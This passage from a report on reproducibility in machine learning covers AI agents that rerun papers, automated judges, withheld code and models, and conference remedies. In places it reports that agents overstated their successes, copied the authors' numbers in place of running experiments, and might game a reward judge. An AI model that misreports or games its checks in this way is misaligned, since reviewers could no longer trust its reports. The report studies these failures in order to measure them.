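A failed attempt counts against the agent only if someone else could have succeeded. To check this, the *ReproBridge* team, from Google and the University of Waterloo, had five people rerun each experiment on separate servers, with optional help from coding agents. Of the 742 spotlight papers at ICML 2026, 241 had code and were not purely theoretical. The team drew 50 of these at random and dropped 14 because of unavailable files, high computing costs or closed models. The main tables of the remaining 36 papers contained 1,463 measurements of the papers' own methods.

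| What happened when people reran it | Measurements | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The published score was within range | 1,029 | 70.3% |
| The experiment ran but gave a different score | 183 | 12.5% |
| Missing files, broken packages or bugs stopped it | 186 | 12.7% |
| It needed too much computing power or restricted access | 65 | 4.4% |

This table is the best available evidence on why reproductions fail when the authors have released some code. About a quarter of the measurements failed because of a wrong number or a defective release. Few failed for lack of resources, though the team had already removed the papers that were most expensive to reproduce. Some of the 183 mismatches may be mistakes by the five people involved, who could have misread an unclear paper in the same way. The team also left out the baselines, so a score in the top row can be reproducible even if the comparison it supports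 is unfair.

Agents then tried the 1,029 measurements that people had confirmed were reproducible. With the files as originally released, four models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, and Gemini 3.8 Flash) succeeded 76.4% of the time on average. With the supplemented files that the *ReproBridge* workflow produces, success rose to 92.6%, and spending on model use fell by about a fifth. The gap between the best and worst model shrank from 21.6 percentage points to 3.9. Much of the difference between strong and weak agents came from how well they could guess what the original files left out.

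*ReproBridge*'s 76.4% and RECLAIM's 41% are hard to compare because *ReproBridge* used stronger models and removed every result that people could not reproduce, while RECLAIM kept such results. Counting the removed results as failures would lower the 76.4% to roughly 54%.

### Training an agent to replicate

Companies are now training models to reproduce research. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) describes Faraday, which researchers at Inherent built from an open model with 27 billion weights. Faraday plans the work and directs a much larger agent, Codex with GPT-5.5, which writes the code.

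They blacked out 310 figures from 100 well-known papers. For each figure, the agent had 60 minutes and a seventh of one H200 GPU to produce the missing figure from a new experiment. Few of the original experiments fit within those limits, so the agent had to design a smaller version that still tested the same idea, which makes the tasks replications rather than reproductions. A judge, also Codex with GPT-5.5, scored each attempt from 0 to 1 on five criteria: how well the figure matched, whether it supported the claim, whether the experiment tested what the paper described, how well the agent used its time, and whether the agent was honest. They trained Faraday by reinforcement learning on 242 of the tasks, with these scores as the reward.

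Faraday scored higher than Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, each working alone, on 60% of the 68 held-out tasks, all from papers that apply AI to science. Its average score was 6% higher than Claude's and 8% higher than GPT-5.5's. Falck and colleagues describe it as more likely to implement the mechanism in question and less likely to hard-code the expected numbers.

Faraday was trained on scores from the same judge that later compared it with its rivals, so part of its lead could come from learning what this judge scores highly. Falck and colleagues collected 117 rankings from 20 people who had PhDs or were studying for one, and these people preferred Faraday's work in cases where the judge also did. That supports the judge's verdicts when Faraday wins, but is weaker evidence about cases where the judge wrongly marked it down. Faraday's scores measure good scientific practice rather than success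 rate, so they cannot be compared with the percentages from SAI or RECLAIM.

### Whose failure is it?

SAI and the *ReproBridge* team both tested highly rated papers from ICML 2026. SAI confirmed a median of 28% to 30% of a paper's claims, while the five people in *ReproBridge* confirmed 70% of all measurements. The two figures differ in more than the use of agents, because SAI also included papers without code and experiments beyond its hardware, and it counted every kind of claim. Still, the gap of about 40 points makes it hard to treat SAI's result as a measure of how much of the research is wrong. If SAI's agents missed sound results as often as those in *ReproBridge*, the 42% that SAI confirmed among finished experiments would correspond to about 55% (0.42 / 0.764). This correction is crude, and it still leaves many claims unconfirmed.

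A claim that an agent fails to reproduce may still be true. Suppose that one claim in ten is false, and that an agent fails on every false claim and on 24% of the true ones. Out of 1,000 claims, it fails on 100 false ones and 216 true ones, so fewer than a third of its failures involve a false claim. If a second agent has the same failure rates and fails independently, both agents fail on the 100 false claims and about 52 true ones, so about two-thirds of their shared failures involve a false claim. In practice the gain is smaller, because both agents will often fail for the same reason, such as a missing file. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) had agents reproduce social-science results and traced the failures both to mistakes by the agents and to papers that left out necessary details.

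An agent's success is better evidence about a paper than a failure, provided that the agent actually ran the experiment. An agent can fail to reproduce a correct result for many reasons, but a wrong program rarely produces the published figure by accident. In nine of RECLAIM's 400 attempts, the agent reported a number copied from the authors' files, and the auditor gave those runs no credit. Agents may also have seen the authors' code during training, which would raise their success rates without making the paper any clearer to a human reader.

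### How reliable the automated judges are

Agents' own reports are a poor guide to whether a reproduction succeeded. In RECLAIM, agents claimed 128 successes, but the auditor confirmed only 73. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 and had 10, while DeepSeek claimed 19 and had 27. Hugging Face's organisers also told their judge not to trust the conclusions in the logbooks.

The judges do better, but they also make mistakes. Three people marked all of RECLAIM's runs without seeing the auditor's scores, and their verdicts on which results the agents had reproduced matched the auditor's with an F1 score of 0.82. If the people also found about 73 successes, they and the auditor agreed on roughly 60, and each side accepted about 13 that the other rejected. In that case, using the human verdicts would hardly change the overall rate of 18%, but it could change the verdict on a particular paper. *PaperBench*'s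 judge agreed with people about as well on individual marks, with an F1 score of 0.83.

A judge's reliability depends heavily on what it has access to. RECLAIM's auditor traced each number back to the program that produced it and could recalculate scores from saved files. Language models that read only a finished manuscript are far less dependable. Salunkhe and colleagues cite a project in which one judge model rated 14% of AI-written papers as good as the human original, while another rated 82% as good.

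Automated checkers that look for specific mistakes and point to the line where each occurs are right more often. People who checked samples of the findings from AuditOwl, the pipeline of Iversen and colleagues, and from Bianchi and colleagues' GPT-5 checker confirmed most of them. A person can confirm such a finding in minutes by opening the file, as with the model that had 6.31% of its weights trained instead of 0.77%. Checking an unexplained failure to reproduce takes longer because it means doing the reproduction again.

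### What it costs

The cost of an agent's reproduction attempt depends mostly on how much of the paper it tries to confirm. The table converts GPU hours to dollars at $2 per H100-hour, the rate Salunkhe and colleagues used.

| Project | What the agent tried to confirm | Computing cost per paper |
|---|---|---|
| ICML 2026 challenge | As many claims as the participant chose | $20 credit, for some participants |
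| RECLAIM | One number from the cheapest suitable experiment | Up to $192 allowed, about $9 used |
| *ReproBridge* | The authors' own results in the main tables | Up to $384 allowed |
| SAI | Every experiment, by estimate | $8,900 (median) |

RECLAIM's runs cost $12.21 each, including model charges, or $66 per result that the auditor confirmed. At that price, a conference could afford to test one central number in each accepted paper. An agent would still fail on many sound papers, so the organisers would need people to investigate the failures, and their time would soon cost more than the computing.

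## Results that outsiders cannot rerun

Volunteers in the ICML challenge could pick papers that suited their budgets. But outsiders cannot rerun some of the field's best-known results, because a rerun would cost more than they can pay or because the company that got the result has withheld something they would need.

### Rebuilding AlphaZero

DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself. DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's own AI processors to play the games and 64 more to train the network. It released neither the code nor the trained model. *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) describes how a team at Facebook rebuilt the Go version from DeepMind's papers.

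The team used 2,000 GPUs to play the games and eight to train the network. The program became stronger than the best human players after nine days, and the full run took 16 days and about 20 million games. If all the GPUs ran throughout, that is about 770,000 GPU hours, or 88 years on a single GPU. Nobody outside DeepMind could compare this with the computation used for AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, because DeepMind had not said how many processors it used to play the games.

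Facebook's team also had to fill gaps in the papers by running experiments, where a team with less computing power would have had to guess. DeepMind had not published the constant that balances exploring untried moves against following promising ones, or the size of the penalty that stops parallel searches from all examining the same move. The team chose the constant by comparing three values in shortened training runs. It set the penalty to 1 and checked that choice by having finished programs play each other. Programs using a penalty of 0.1 won only 22% of their games against programs using 1, and those using 5 won 30%.

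This team's first program beat four of the world's top 30 professionals by 20 games to none, but nobody, including the team, can train it again because the team changed the code during training. The professionals never played the later, documented version, so Tian and colleagues infer that it is superhuman from its wins over the first.

Gundersen cites AlphaZero's self-play as an experiment that others can reproduce "with relative ease", because all of it happens inside a computer. That is true in principle, but in practice it was true for a company with 2,000 GPUs available. Pineau and colleagues argued that cost need not prevent reproduction, and they could cite AlphaGo as an example because groups like Facebook's had taken on the work of reproducing it.

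The computation needed for a particular result tends to fall over time. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) introduced KataGo, a program that learned about 50 times more efficiently than Facebook's and won 246 of 400 games against it in one match. The factor of 50 roughly compares how many times each program ran its neural network during training, so it does not convert exactly into GPU hours. If it did, 770,000 GPU hours would shrink to about 15,000, which is almost two years on one GPU but manageable for a university with a shared cluster.

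Academics can also train more than people often assume. Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed university researchers in 2024, then timed training runs on the kind of hardware the respondents had. Pythia-1B, a small language model originally trained on 64 GPUs in three days, took three to 18 days on four GPUs. But the largest models need thousands of times as much computing. Outsiders can therefore eventually afford to check an old result, while the newest results, which most affect what people believe about AI, remain too expensive to check.

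### What a single run leaves unknown

Facebook's team reported one full training run, which can't show how much scores vary between runs. Even with two runs, if scores follow the normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation would extend from about 0.45 to 32 times the measured one. Reliably detecting a difference of one standard deviation between two training methods takes 16 runs of each, which would have used about 25 million GPU hours.

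How much a rerun matters depends on the claim. One successful run is enough to prove that self-play can produce a superhuman Go program, but it cannot show how often the method succeeds or whether a variant that scores slightly better is really an improvement. Companies that train a large model once and compare it with last year's have good evidence that this particular model scores higher, but weak evidence that a particular change in the training method is the reason.

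The Go program's strength rose and fell during training, and the swings did not shrink when the team reduced the learning rate. Tian and colleagues compared versions saved at different points and kept one from about 86% of the way through. They rated it about 150 Elo points (the rating scale used in chess) above the first program, which corresponds to winning about 70% of games. The final version won only about 60%. Choosing which saved version to publish can therefore make a method look stronger, though swings within one run do not show how much separate runs would differ.

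Releasing the trained model, as Facebook did, solves part of the problem. Anyone with one GPU can test how well the model plays, but not whether the published recipe would produce such a model again.

### Google's breast-cancer system

In January 2020, researchers at Google Health and their partners reported in *Nature* that their AI system could outperform radiologists at reading mammograms under some conditions. Haibe-Kains, Adam and colleagues (2020) replied in *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence* that nobody could check the work, because Google had withheld its code and the paper left out settings needed to rebuild the system.

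The system consisted of three networks, and the critics listed six training settings for each, such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. Two of the 18 did not apply. Of the other 16, Google's paper omitted eight and left one unclear. It also did not give the settings for the random changes made to the training images, which can considerably affect a model's performance.

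Google's team had explained that the training code depended on internal tools and hardware. Haibe-Kains and colleagues answered that the team could publish the code anyway, with small artificial examples of the data. If patients' images had to stay private, Google could release the model's prediction and the correct diagnosis for each case, so that outsiders could recalculate the accuracy figures without seeing the mammograms. Failing that, a few trained investigators could get access to the data.

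Google's reply, printed with the criticism, acknowledged that settings had been omitted and supplied them in an addendum. The team wrote that any researcher could apply for the larger of its two datasets, which another group had already used, and that the other belonged to an American hospital system. It considered the unreleased code of little scientific value because most of it moved data around Google's own computers. It also refused to release the trained model, explaining that regulators usually treat such software as a medical device, that doctors might use it without approval, and that an attacker might be able to extract patient information from the weights. The team added that medical technology has to remain commercially sustainable.

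Concern for patients is a good reason to withhold images and a plausible one to withhold weights, but it does not justify withholding a learning rate. Google's team said that it had tried to document all the relevant methods while keeping the paper accessible to doctors and other scientists. A short table of the missing settings in the supplement would have served both aims. The team did not respond to the proposal to publish predictions and diagnoses, which would have taken little effort and let outsiders check the main comparison. The commercial motive is legitimate, but a company could have the same motive to withhold details of a system that did not work. Both sides had potential conflicts of interest, since the Google authors owned stock in the company and several of the critics had stakes in or advised other firms, some of them in medical AI.

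The exchange appeared nine months after the original paper. Readers got the missing settings only because 22 scientists and the board of a scientific society had complained in print.

### GPT-4 and AlphaFold 3

OpenAI's technical report on its language model GPT-4, published in March 2023, withheld much more than Google had. It gave scores on examinations and benchmarks but no details of the model's architecture, size, training data, training compute or training method. OpenAI cited competition and the safety implications of large models. Without these details, outsiders could not rebuild GPT-4 and could only send it questions and score the answers. They could repeat the published tests on whatever version OpenAI was offering at the time, but could not check whether the test questions had been in the training data.

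Objections from scientists can lead a company to release its code, as happened with AlphaFold 3, a program that predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules. Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs described it in *Nature* in May 2024. The paper included pseudocode but not the code itself, and other researchers could use the program only through a website that limited daily use and restricted which molecules they could study. Hundreds of scientists signed a letter of protest, partly because *Nature*'s policy is that authors should share code. DeepMind promised to release the code within six months and did so in November, although academics had to apply for the weights and could not use them commercially.

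By then, the Chinese company Baidu and the American start-up Chai Discovery had released similar models based on the published description of AlphaFold 3. Hicsonmez and colleagues argue that a company gains little by publishing a paper while hiding its code. If the paper contains enough to rebuild the method, as with AlphaFold 3, rivals lose only a little time. If it does not, as with GPT-4, the paper has little scientific value. But a six-month lead can be worth a great deal to a company. Hicsonmez and colleagues also assume that those able to rebuild the method have the money to do so, which was true of Baidu but not of most of the scientists who signed the letter.

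### Models that disappear

Researchers who use someone else's closed model also risk losing access to it, because its owner can withdraw it. OpenAI released Codex, a model that writes computer code, in August 2021. In March 2023, it gave three days' notice that it would end support for the model. *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models*, an article in the newsletter AI Snake Oil, counts about a hundred academic papers that used Codex, though it later refers to "hundreds" that could no longer be reproduced. Kapoor and Narayanan, who write the newsletter, conclude that closed models have become research infrastructure under private control.

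The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead* reports that OpenAI told users to switch to GPT-3.5 Turbo, a newer model that was probably better at programming. Switching makes sense for someone building a product, but it doesn't help someone check a published result. If a paper reported that a technique improved Codex's score by five points, the claim may be correct even if the technique does nothing for GPT-3.5. OpenAI later let researchers apply to keep using Codex, so it could have preserved access from the beginning.

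The problem persisted three years later, when four of the ICML papers that SAI audited relied on withdrawn models. 机器之心 notes that those results can no longer be reproduced, however much money or time is spent.

The European Open Source AI Index, which rates models by how open they are, concludes that researchers should use only strictly open ones. This is good advice for a study that does not depend on a particular language model, because anyone can keep a copy of the weights. It does not help researchers who want to know how often a popular commercial chatbot gives wrong medical advice, since they have to test that chatbot. They can record the exact version and date, and publish every question and answer. If the model disappears, others can still check the scoring and the statistics, though they cannot ask it new questions.

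In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, committed to keeping the weights of all its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. Anthropic could therefore make an old model available again, but the commitment does not give outside researchers any right to use one.

### Claims about the speed of AI progress

Companies also make claims about their own research that outsiders cannot check. One of the most important is how much AI systems are speeding up the development of new ones. METR, a California non-profit that tests advanced AI models, made the most thorough outside attempt so far to examine such a claim in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

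Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff equivalent to two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR was not paid, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. METR estimated that since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

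That interval covers only part of the uncertainty. When METR varied its analysis choices, the estimate ranged from 1.1 (hardly any acceleration) to 2.9. When it included other developers' models, the figure was 1.4. This may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the rise since then. Overall, METR judged the speed-up to be about two, and it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

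These estimates also draw on evidence beyond the index, most of which is secret. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it aimed to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had negotiated the right to say that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it listed which kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. It also warned that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore know that two groups of researchers found the same data hard to interpret, but they cannot examine it themselves.

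Even the index is difficult to check from outside. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at publicly released models could argue that, apart from one jump, the pace had not changed. The case for a steady acceleration is much stronger with the models that Anthropic has not released, and nobody outside the company can run a benchmark on those. Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and thinks its development is dangerously fast, would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them if they were necessary to get a report at all. Mowshowitz proposes that Congress demand the full version.

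Anthropic's reason is a serious one. Describing what made research faster could well help others speed up, and someone who fears rapid progress has grounds to keep those details secret. But secrecy also protects Anthropic's lead over its rivals. Both motives would lead to the same redactions, so outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed.

Anthropic had relied on private evidence before. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, about the company's February 2026 risk report, notes that the report relied substantially on non-public tests, monitoring and a staff survey. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic's explanation of a large jump in its Mythos model's abilities. Based on interviews with the people involved, the company attributed the jump to human researchers rather than to help from AI. It called the interviews its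 most direct evidence, but also the evidence it could least support in public.

### What trusted reviewers can and cannot replace

The argument for showing secret evidence to selected reviewers is that they can catch things the public would miss. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic said in its public risk report of August 2026 that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put the central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR, which read both versions, calculated from the private figures that one of the main indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models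 was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold, which readers could not have worked out from the public report.

The arrangement has weaknesses, some of which METR acknowledges. The company decides whom to admit and what the reviewer may print. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, from an earlier exercise with several companies, says that METR's dependence on good relations with the companies shaped the process, for instance by letting participants drop out silently. Some details that supported METR's main points were removed from that report without a note. There is also no second reviewer to contradict the first. METR studied Anthropic's data but did not repeat the training runs, so its work is more like an audit with unusually good access than a reproduction.

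How much a company needs to withhold depends on its reason:

| Reason | What it can justify keeping back | What outsiders could still get |
|---|---|---|
| Patients' privacy | Images, and perhaps weights | Code, settings, predictions with diagnoses |
| Misuse | Weights or methods that make harm easier | Test results, and access for vetted researchers |
| Competition | Code and training methods, for a time | Weights and the code to run them, and the rest later |
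| Speeding up rivals | Which changes to training worked | A reviewer's findings, and a list of what is missing |

Releasing a system in stages suits the second and third reasons, because both weaken over time. OpenAI published GPT-2, an earlier language model, in four sizes between February and November 2019 while it watched for abuse. AlphaFold 3's code came out six months after the paper, though only because of the protest. A delay gives a company its head start, and outsiders can still check the work eventually if the company sets the release date in advance. Staged release does not help protect patients' privacy, because the need for that protection does not weaken over time.

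Hicsonmez and colleagues suggest that teams that cannot share code at least submit their training logs with the paper. Training software already produces these logs, which record how a model's error changes during a run, and they rarely reveal anything private or commercially sensitive. They would be especially useful for runs too expensive to repeat, since they show that the run took place and how steady it was. Dishonest authors could still train on test data without the logs showing it.

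At the other extreme, the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit organisation in Seattle, publishes fully open language models called OLMo, with their training data, code, logs and many versions saved during training. Anyone can search the data for test questions, which is impossible with GPT-4. A group that cannot afford the whole training run can start from a saved version and repeat only the last part. OLMo shows that a language model can be useful without being secret, but it does not disprove the companies' argument about competition, because the institute does not depend on selling its models and the strongest models are still closed. Researchers can use OLMo to test general claims about how language models learn, but not a company's claims about its own models.

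Most companies are much less open than this. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by a Stanford-led group of researchers, scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose about their models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in the December 2025 edition, in which companies disclosed the least about training data, training compute and how people use their models. Part of the fall may be due to new questions and the inclusion of companies the index had not scored before. Scores ranged from 14, for xAI and the image company Midjourney, to 95 for IBM. IBM sells its models to businesses, so a commercial developer can disclose nearly everything the index asks about, but IBM is not competing to build the most capable model and has fewer secrets that rivals would want.

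## What is known about the remedies

Conferences can set conditions for the papers they publish, though they cannot make a company explain how it trained its products. Since 2018 they have introduced checklists, code policies and special tracks for reproduction work, and researchers have proposed better software habits and new kinds of checks. For most of these remedies, the only evidence is a count of how many people adopted them. In the table, "tested" means that someone compared outcomes with and without the remedy.

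| Remedy | Cause it targets | What researchers have measured | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several paired runs of each method | Chance differences between runs | In simulations, missed improvements fell from about 75% to about 30% | Tested |
| Deterministic settings | Implementation-level variance | A language model gave identical answers, but ran 34% to 62% slower | Tested |
| Instructions and launch scripts added to released code | Missing details | AI agents' success rose from 76.4% to 92.6% | Tested, on agents |
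| Checklists | Missing details | Authors' answers, reviewers' opinions, trends in disclosure | Uptake only |
| Code policies | Missing code | Share of papers with code | Uptake only |
| Badges for released files | Missing or short-lived files | Whether the files stay online | Uptake only |
| Package lists, automated tests | Code that no longer runs | Share of repositories that have them | Uptake only |
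| Reproduction challenges and tracks | Little credit for reproduction work | Number of participants and reports | Uptake only |
| Reviewers' checks of logs and result files | Wrong or invented numbers | The time five reviewers needed | Untested |
| Badges for checks after publication | Few people rerun published work | Nothing yet | Untested |
| A track for refutations | Errors that nobody corrects | Nothing yet | Untested |

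All the tested remedies are technical, because a programmer can run the same experiment with and without a fix, while a conference that changes its rules for every author at once has no comparison group.

### Checklists and code policies

The best-documented programme is the one NeurIPS ran in 2019, which Pineau and colleagues describe as having three parts: a compulsory checklist, a code policy and a reproduction challenge. Checklists had already helped pilots and surgeons, and one for reporting clinical trials had made published reports more complete. The NeurIPS checklist was an edited version of one Pineau had proposed the year before. It had 17 items, including excluded data, hyperparameter ranges and the number of runs. Researchers marked each item "yes", "no" or "not applicable" when they submitted a paper, and again with the final version. In the invented example of the animal classifier,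 the researchers had deleted 200 photographs and would have had to answer the item on excluded data.

Some answers suggest that authors read the questions loosely. Although 87% said they had clearly defined their measures, 36% marked error bars as not applicable. Only 9% of submissions were mainly theoretical, so at least 27% came from authors in other areas who thought error bars did not apply.

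The code policy covered papers that presented experiments with a new algorithm. NeurIPS expected their authors to release code by the deadline for final versions but did not enforce this. Authors could submit a rewritten program instead of the one that had produced the results, and could leave out private data or commercial software if they explained why. Fewer than half of the papers at NeurIPS 2018 came with code. In 2019, 40% of submissions and 74% of final papers included code. At ICML, which also encouraged code that year, the figures were 36% and 67%.

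Pineau and colleagues concluded that a voluntary policy was enough for now. But code sharing was already rising before the checklists, and a link does not guarantee usable code. Hicsonmez and colleagues could download training or test code for only 38% of NeurIPS 2021 papers. Some links had probably died by then, but if 74% of papers had originally linked to code and a quarter of those links had died, as in their 2024 sample, about 56% would still have had working links.

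Reviewers reported that code was provided in 5,298 cases, that they looked at it in 2,255 (43%) and that they found it useful in 1,315. In another 3,881 cases they wished they had it. Only 34% said the checklist answers helped them judge a paper, and these reviewers gave higher scores. Pineau and colleagues take the higher scores as a sign that the checklist is useful to authors and reviewers, but reviewers who like a paper may simply rate its checklist answers more generously. The team acknowledges that it has no conclusive evidence that the programme improved the papers. NeurIPS could get such evidence, because it already runs randomised experiments on its review process, according to its handbook (NeurIPS, 2026). For example, it could show the checklist answers to half of the reviewers, or tell a random sample of authors in advance that it will check their answers.

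NeurIPS (2021) replaced the checklist with a broader one that also covers ethics and reuses some of the original wording. ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions to the main conferences on language processing, based its own list largely on that version. By 2022, NeurIPS was asking whether authors had supplied the exact command and software environment for their main results, including the baselines, whose code authors often leave out.

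The main objection to checklists is that conferences rarely check the answers. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) argues that a checklist "verifies intention, not execution", and that someone who invented their results could fill one in just as easily. At NeurIPS 2024 a language model helped authors compare their answers with their papers, but it could check only whether a paper claimed to report error bars. In *Reproducibility in NLP*, Magnusson and colleagues (2023) studied an earlier checklist for language processing, which required authors to say whether they had included each detail but did not require them to include any. According to *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (2026), they found that some of the 10,405 submissions gave the same answer to every item, and that papers with more "yes" answers were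 accepted more often.

That correlation puts conferences in a difficult position. Authors have a reason to answer "yes" even when it is false if a "no" hurts their paper's chances, but little reason to do the work if it doesn't. NeurIPS has chosen to protect honest answers by telling reviewers that a "no" is typically not grounds for rejection.

One remedy is to check authors' claims that their results can be reproduced. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes an audit in which authors listed how to produce each figure and table in the main text and said whether their files could reproduce it fully, partly or not at all. An AI agent then ran the code where it could, compared the output with the paper and drafted questions for the authors about any mismatch. This makes false claims riskier for authors, though an agent can also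 fail to reproduce results from sound code.

Most leading venues still let authors decide whether to release code. The table draws on the conferences' rules and on a summary in *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (López-Moreno, Kim and Dolores-Cuenca, 2026).

| Venue | Rules in 2026 |
|---|---|
| NeurIPS | Compulsory checklist. Code is optional in the main track, and reviewers need not read it |
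| AAAI | Compulsory checklist, which counts towards the decision |
| ICML | Code is optional. Its availability counts towards the decision, but reviewers choose whether to look |
| ICLR | A reproducibility statement and code are both optional |
| IJCAI | Authors need not submit code if reviewers can judge reproducibility from the description |
| CVPR | Compulsory form about the hardware used. Code is optional |
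| *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* | Editors reject papers with an incomplete checklist. Code is optional |

Hicsonmez and colleagues point out that VLDB, a leading database conference, requires code. Machine-learning conferences have been reluctant to require it because some authors have good reasons not to release theirs, such as patients' privacy.

### Credit for checking other people's work

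A researcher who spends three months confirming someone else's result has no new method to present, and reviewers at the main conferences look for novelty. The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge tries to give researchers credit for this work. Joelle Pineau started it at ICLR in 2018, and many of the early participants were students who reproduced a paper as a course project. At NeurIPS 2019, teams from 73 institutions signed up to reproduce 173 of the 1,427 accepted papers and submitted 84 reports for review.

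The organisers have gradually made taking part more prestigious. According to the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, the best reports appeared at first in ReScience C, and from 2023 in the better-known journal TMLR. In 2025 the challenge held its own conference at Princeton, and in 2026 it became an official track at NeurIPS. A paper must pass TMLR's normal review, after which a committee checks only that it fits the track. The challenge's website lists 16 accepted papers, to be presented in Sydney on 10 December 2026. They include the min-p critique and the winner of the Best Paper Award, a study of NeurIPS 2025 code by Iversen and colleagues.

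Sixteen papers is far fewer than the thousands that the main conferences accept each year, and fewer than the 84 reports of 2019. In two cases, two of the sixteen study the same original paper. The drop is partly deliberate, since a journal paper requires much more work than a course project, and the organisers now prefer work that also tests a claim in new settings. The challenge therefore produces better studies than it used to, but it cannot be used to estimate how often results fail to reproduce. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* describes the track as an experiment, excludes its papers from the NeurIPS proceedings, and recommends but does not require that authors share their code.

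Other communities have set up similar schemes. ECIR, a conference on search technology, accepts careful studies under its *Call for Reproducibility Papers* whether or not the reproduction succeeds. (ECIR uses "reproducibility" for work by a different team with a different set-up, which this report calls replication.) BlackboxNLP, a workshop on how language models work, asks participants in its 2026 challenge to test published results against stronger baselines as well as random and trivial ones. These tests are meant to expose weak comparisons that an exact rerun would miss.

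In 2024, the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* adopted its checklist and structured abstracts, which present the key parts of a paper under fixed headings. It also introduced badges for papers with available data or code or with an independent reproduction, and began publishing reports by people who have reproduced one of its papers. Hicsonmez and colleagues describe these measures but give no evidence of their effect.

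ACM conferences and journals have awarded badges to papers since 2017. Some certify that a paper's files are available, complete or easy to reuse, and others that someone has obtained the results again. López-Moreno and colleagues cite a study which found that papers whose files had gone through this evaluation did not generally attract more attention, but that the files of those with an "Artifacts Available" badge were more likely to stay online. The badge may not be the cause, since authors who intend to maintain their files have more reason to apply for one.

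Keeping files online is difficult. Papers with Code, a website that linked papers to code and benchmark scores, had belonged to Facebook since 2019 and went offline in mid-2025. Volunteers had contributed many of its entries, and some of that information is permanently lost. The computer-systems conference EuroSys does not accept a GitHub page as permanent storage, and NeurIPS recommends that authors in its reproducibility track deposit their code in the Software Heritage Archive, which gives it a permanent identifier.

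### A track for refutations

A paper can be reproducible and still be wrong. Schaeffer's group therefore proposed in 2025 that the main conferences open a "Refutations and Critiques" track, which would also accept papers about weak baselines, unrealistic assumptions and misleading conclusions. The group argues that journals can correct or retract papers, but conferences generally have no way to attach a correction and cannot make authors withdraw accepted work. Critics turn to blogs and social media, where nobody reviews their claims and the better-known side has an advantage. Even a published critique can go unnoticed. For example, one rebuttal of a well-known paper on adversarial examples (inputs designed to fool a model) has 2% as many citations as that paper.

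Under the proposal, reviewers would ask whether a critique is rigorous, constructive and about something that matters, and the original authors could respond. NeurIPS would link an accepted critique to the paper it criticises.

One objection is that critics can already publish in the main track, and a critical study of reinforcement learning won an award at NeurIPS in 2021. Schaeffer's group replies that such papers are the exception, because reviewers are often indifferent to the paper under attack and sometimes connected to its authors. Another objection is that refutations can be wrong too. The group cites a case in which researchers found errors in the experiments behind their own refutation and had to revise their claims. It argues that strict review and a reply from the original authors would reduce this risk.

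NeurIPS has since adopted part of the idea. In 2026 it let authors label a submission "Negative Results", but it asks reviewers to accept such a paper only if the result contradicts a popular belief and bears on an important question. A careful demonstration that an ordinary method does not work as advertised would probably not qualify. The reproducibility track has been more open to refutations. It accepted the min-p critique, which is the kind of paper Schaeffer's group had in mind, although the critique appears in a different publication from the paper it corrects.

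### Better software habits

Authors can solve some problems without any change in the rules. The cheapest fix is a file that lists the exact version of every software package. Many repositories lack one, and encouragement seems to have done little. NeurIPS began asking for these files in 2020, yet Wolter and Veeramacheneni found them no more often in the repositories of its 2024 papers than in those from ICML or ICLR, and fewer of the NeurIPS repositories had a licence. (The comparison is rough, because Wolter and Veeramacheneni saw the repositories as they were in 2025.)

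A package list leaves out the operating system and the graphics drivers. Programs such as Docker can store much of the operating system along with the code in a "container", which other people can run on their own machines. The container does not include the GPU, however, and a different model of GPU may still round numbers differently.

Automated tests are short programs that check whether other code does what its author intended, and they could catch some of the errors that never cause a crash. For the animal classifier, a few lines could check that no photograph is in both the training and the test set. Wolter and Veeramacheneni acknowledge that training code is slow to test and that a neural network often has no single correct output. They recommend testing only where it is efficient and accepting "no" as an answer when the authors have a good reason. Their strongest argument is that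 several people usually work on the same code, and a newcomer can tell at once from the tests if a change has broken something.

Fostiropoulos and colleagues often found hyperparameters scattered. A program would prevent this by reading them from a single configuration file at the start and saving that file with the results. Their evidence that a single file makes reproduction more likely is weak, but a team that saves its settings automatically does not have to reconstruct them later.

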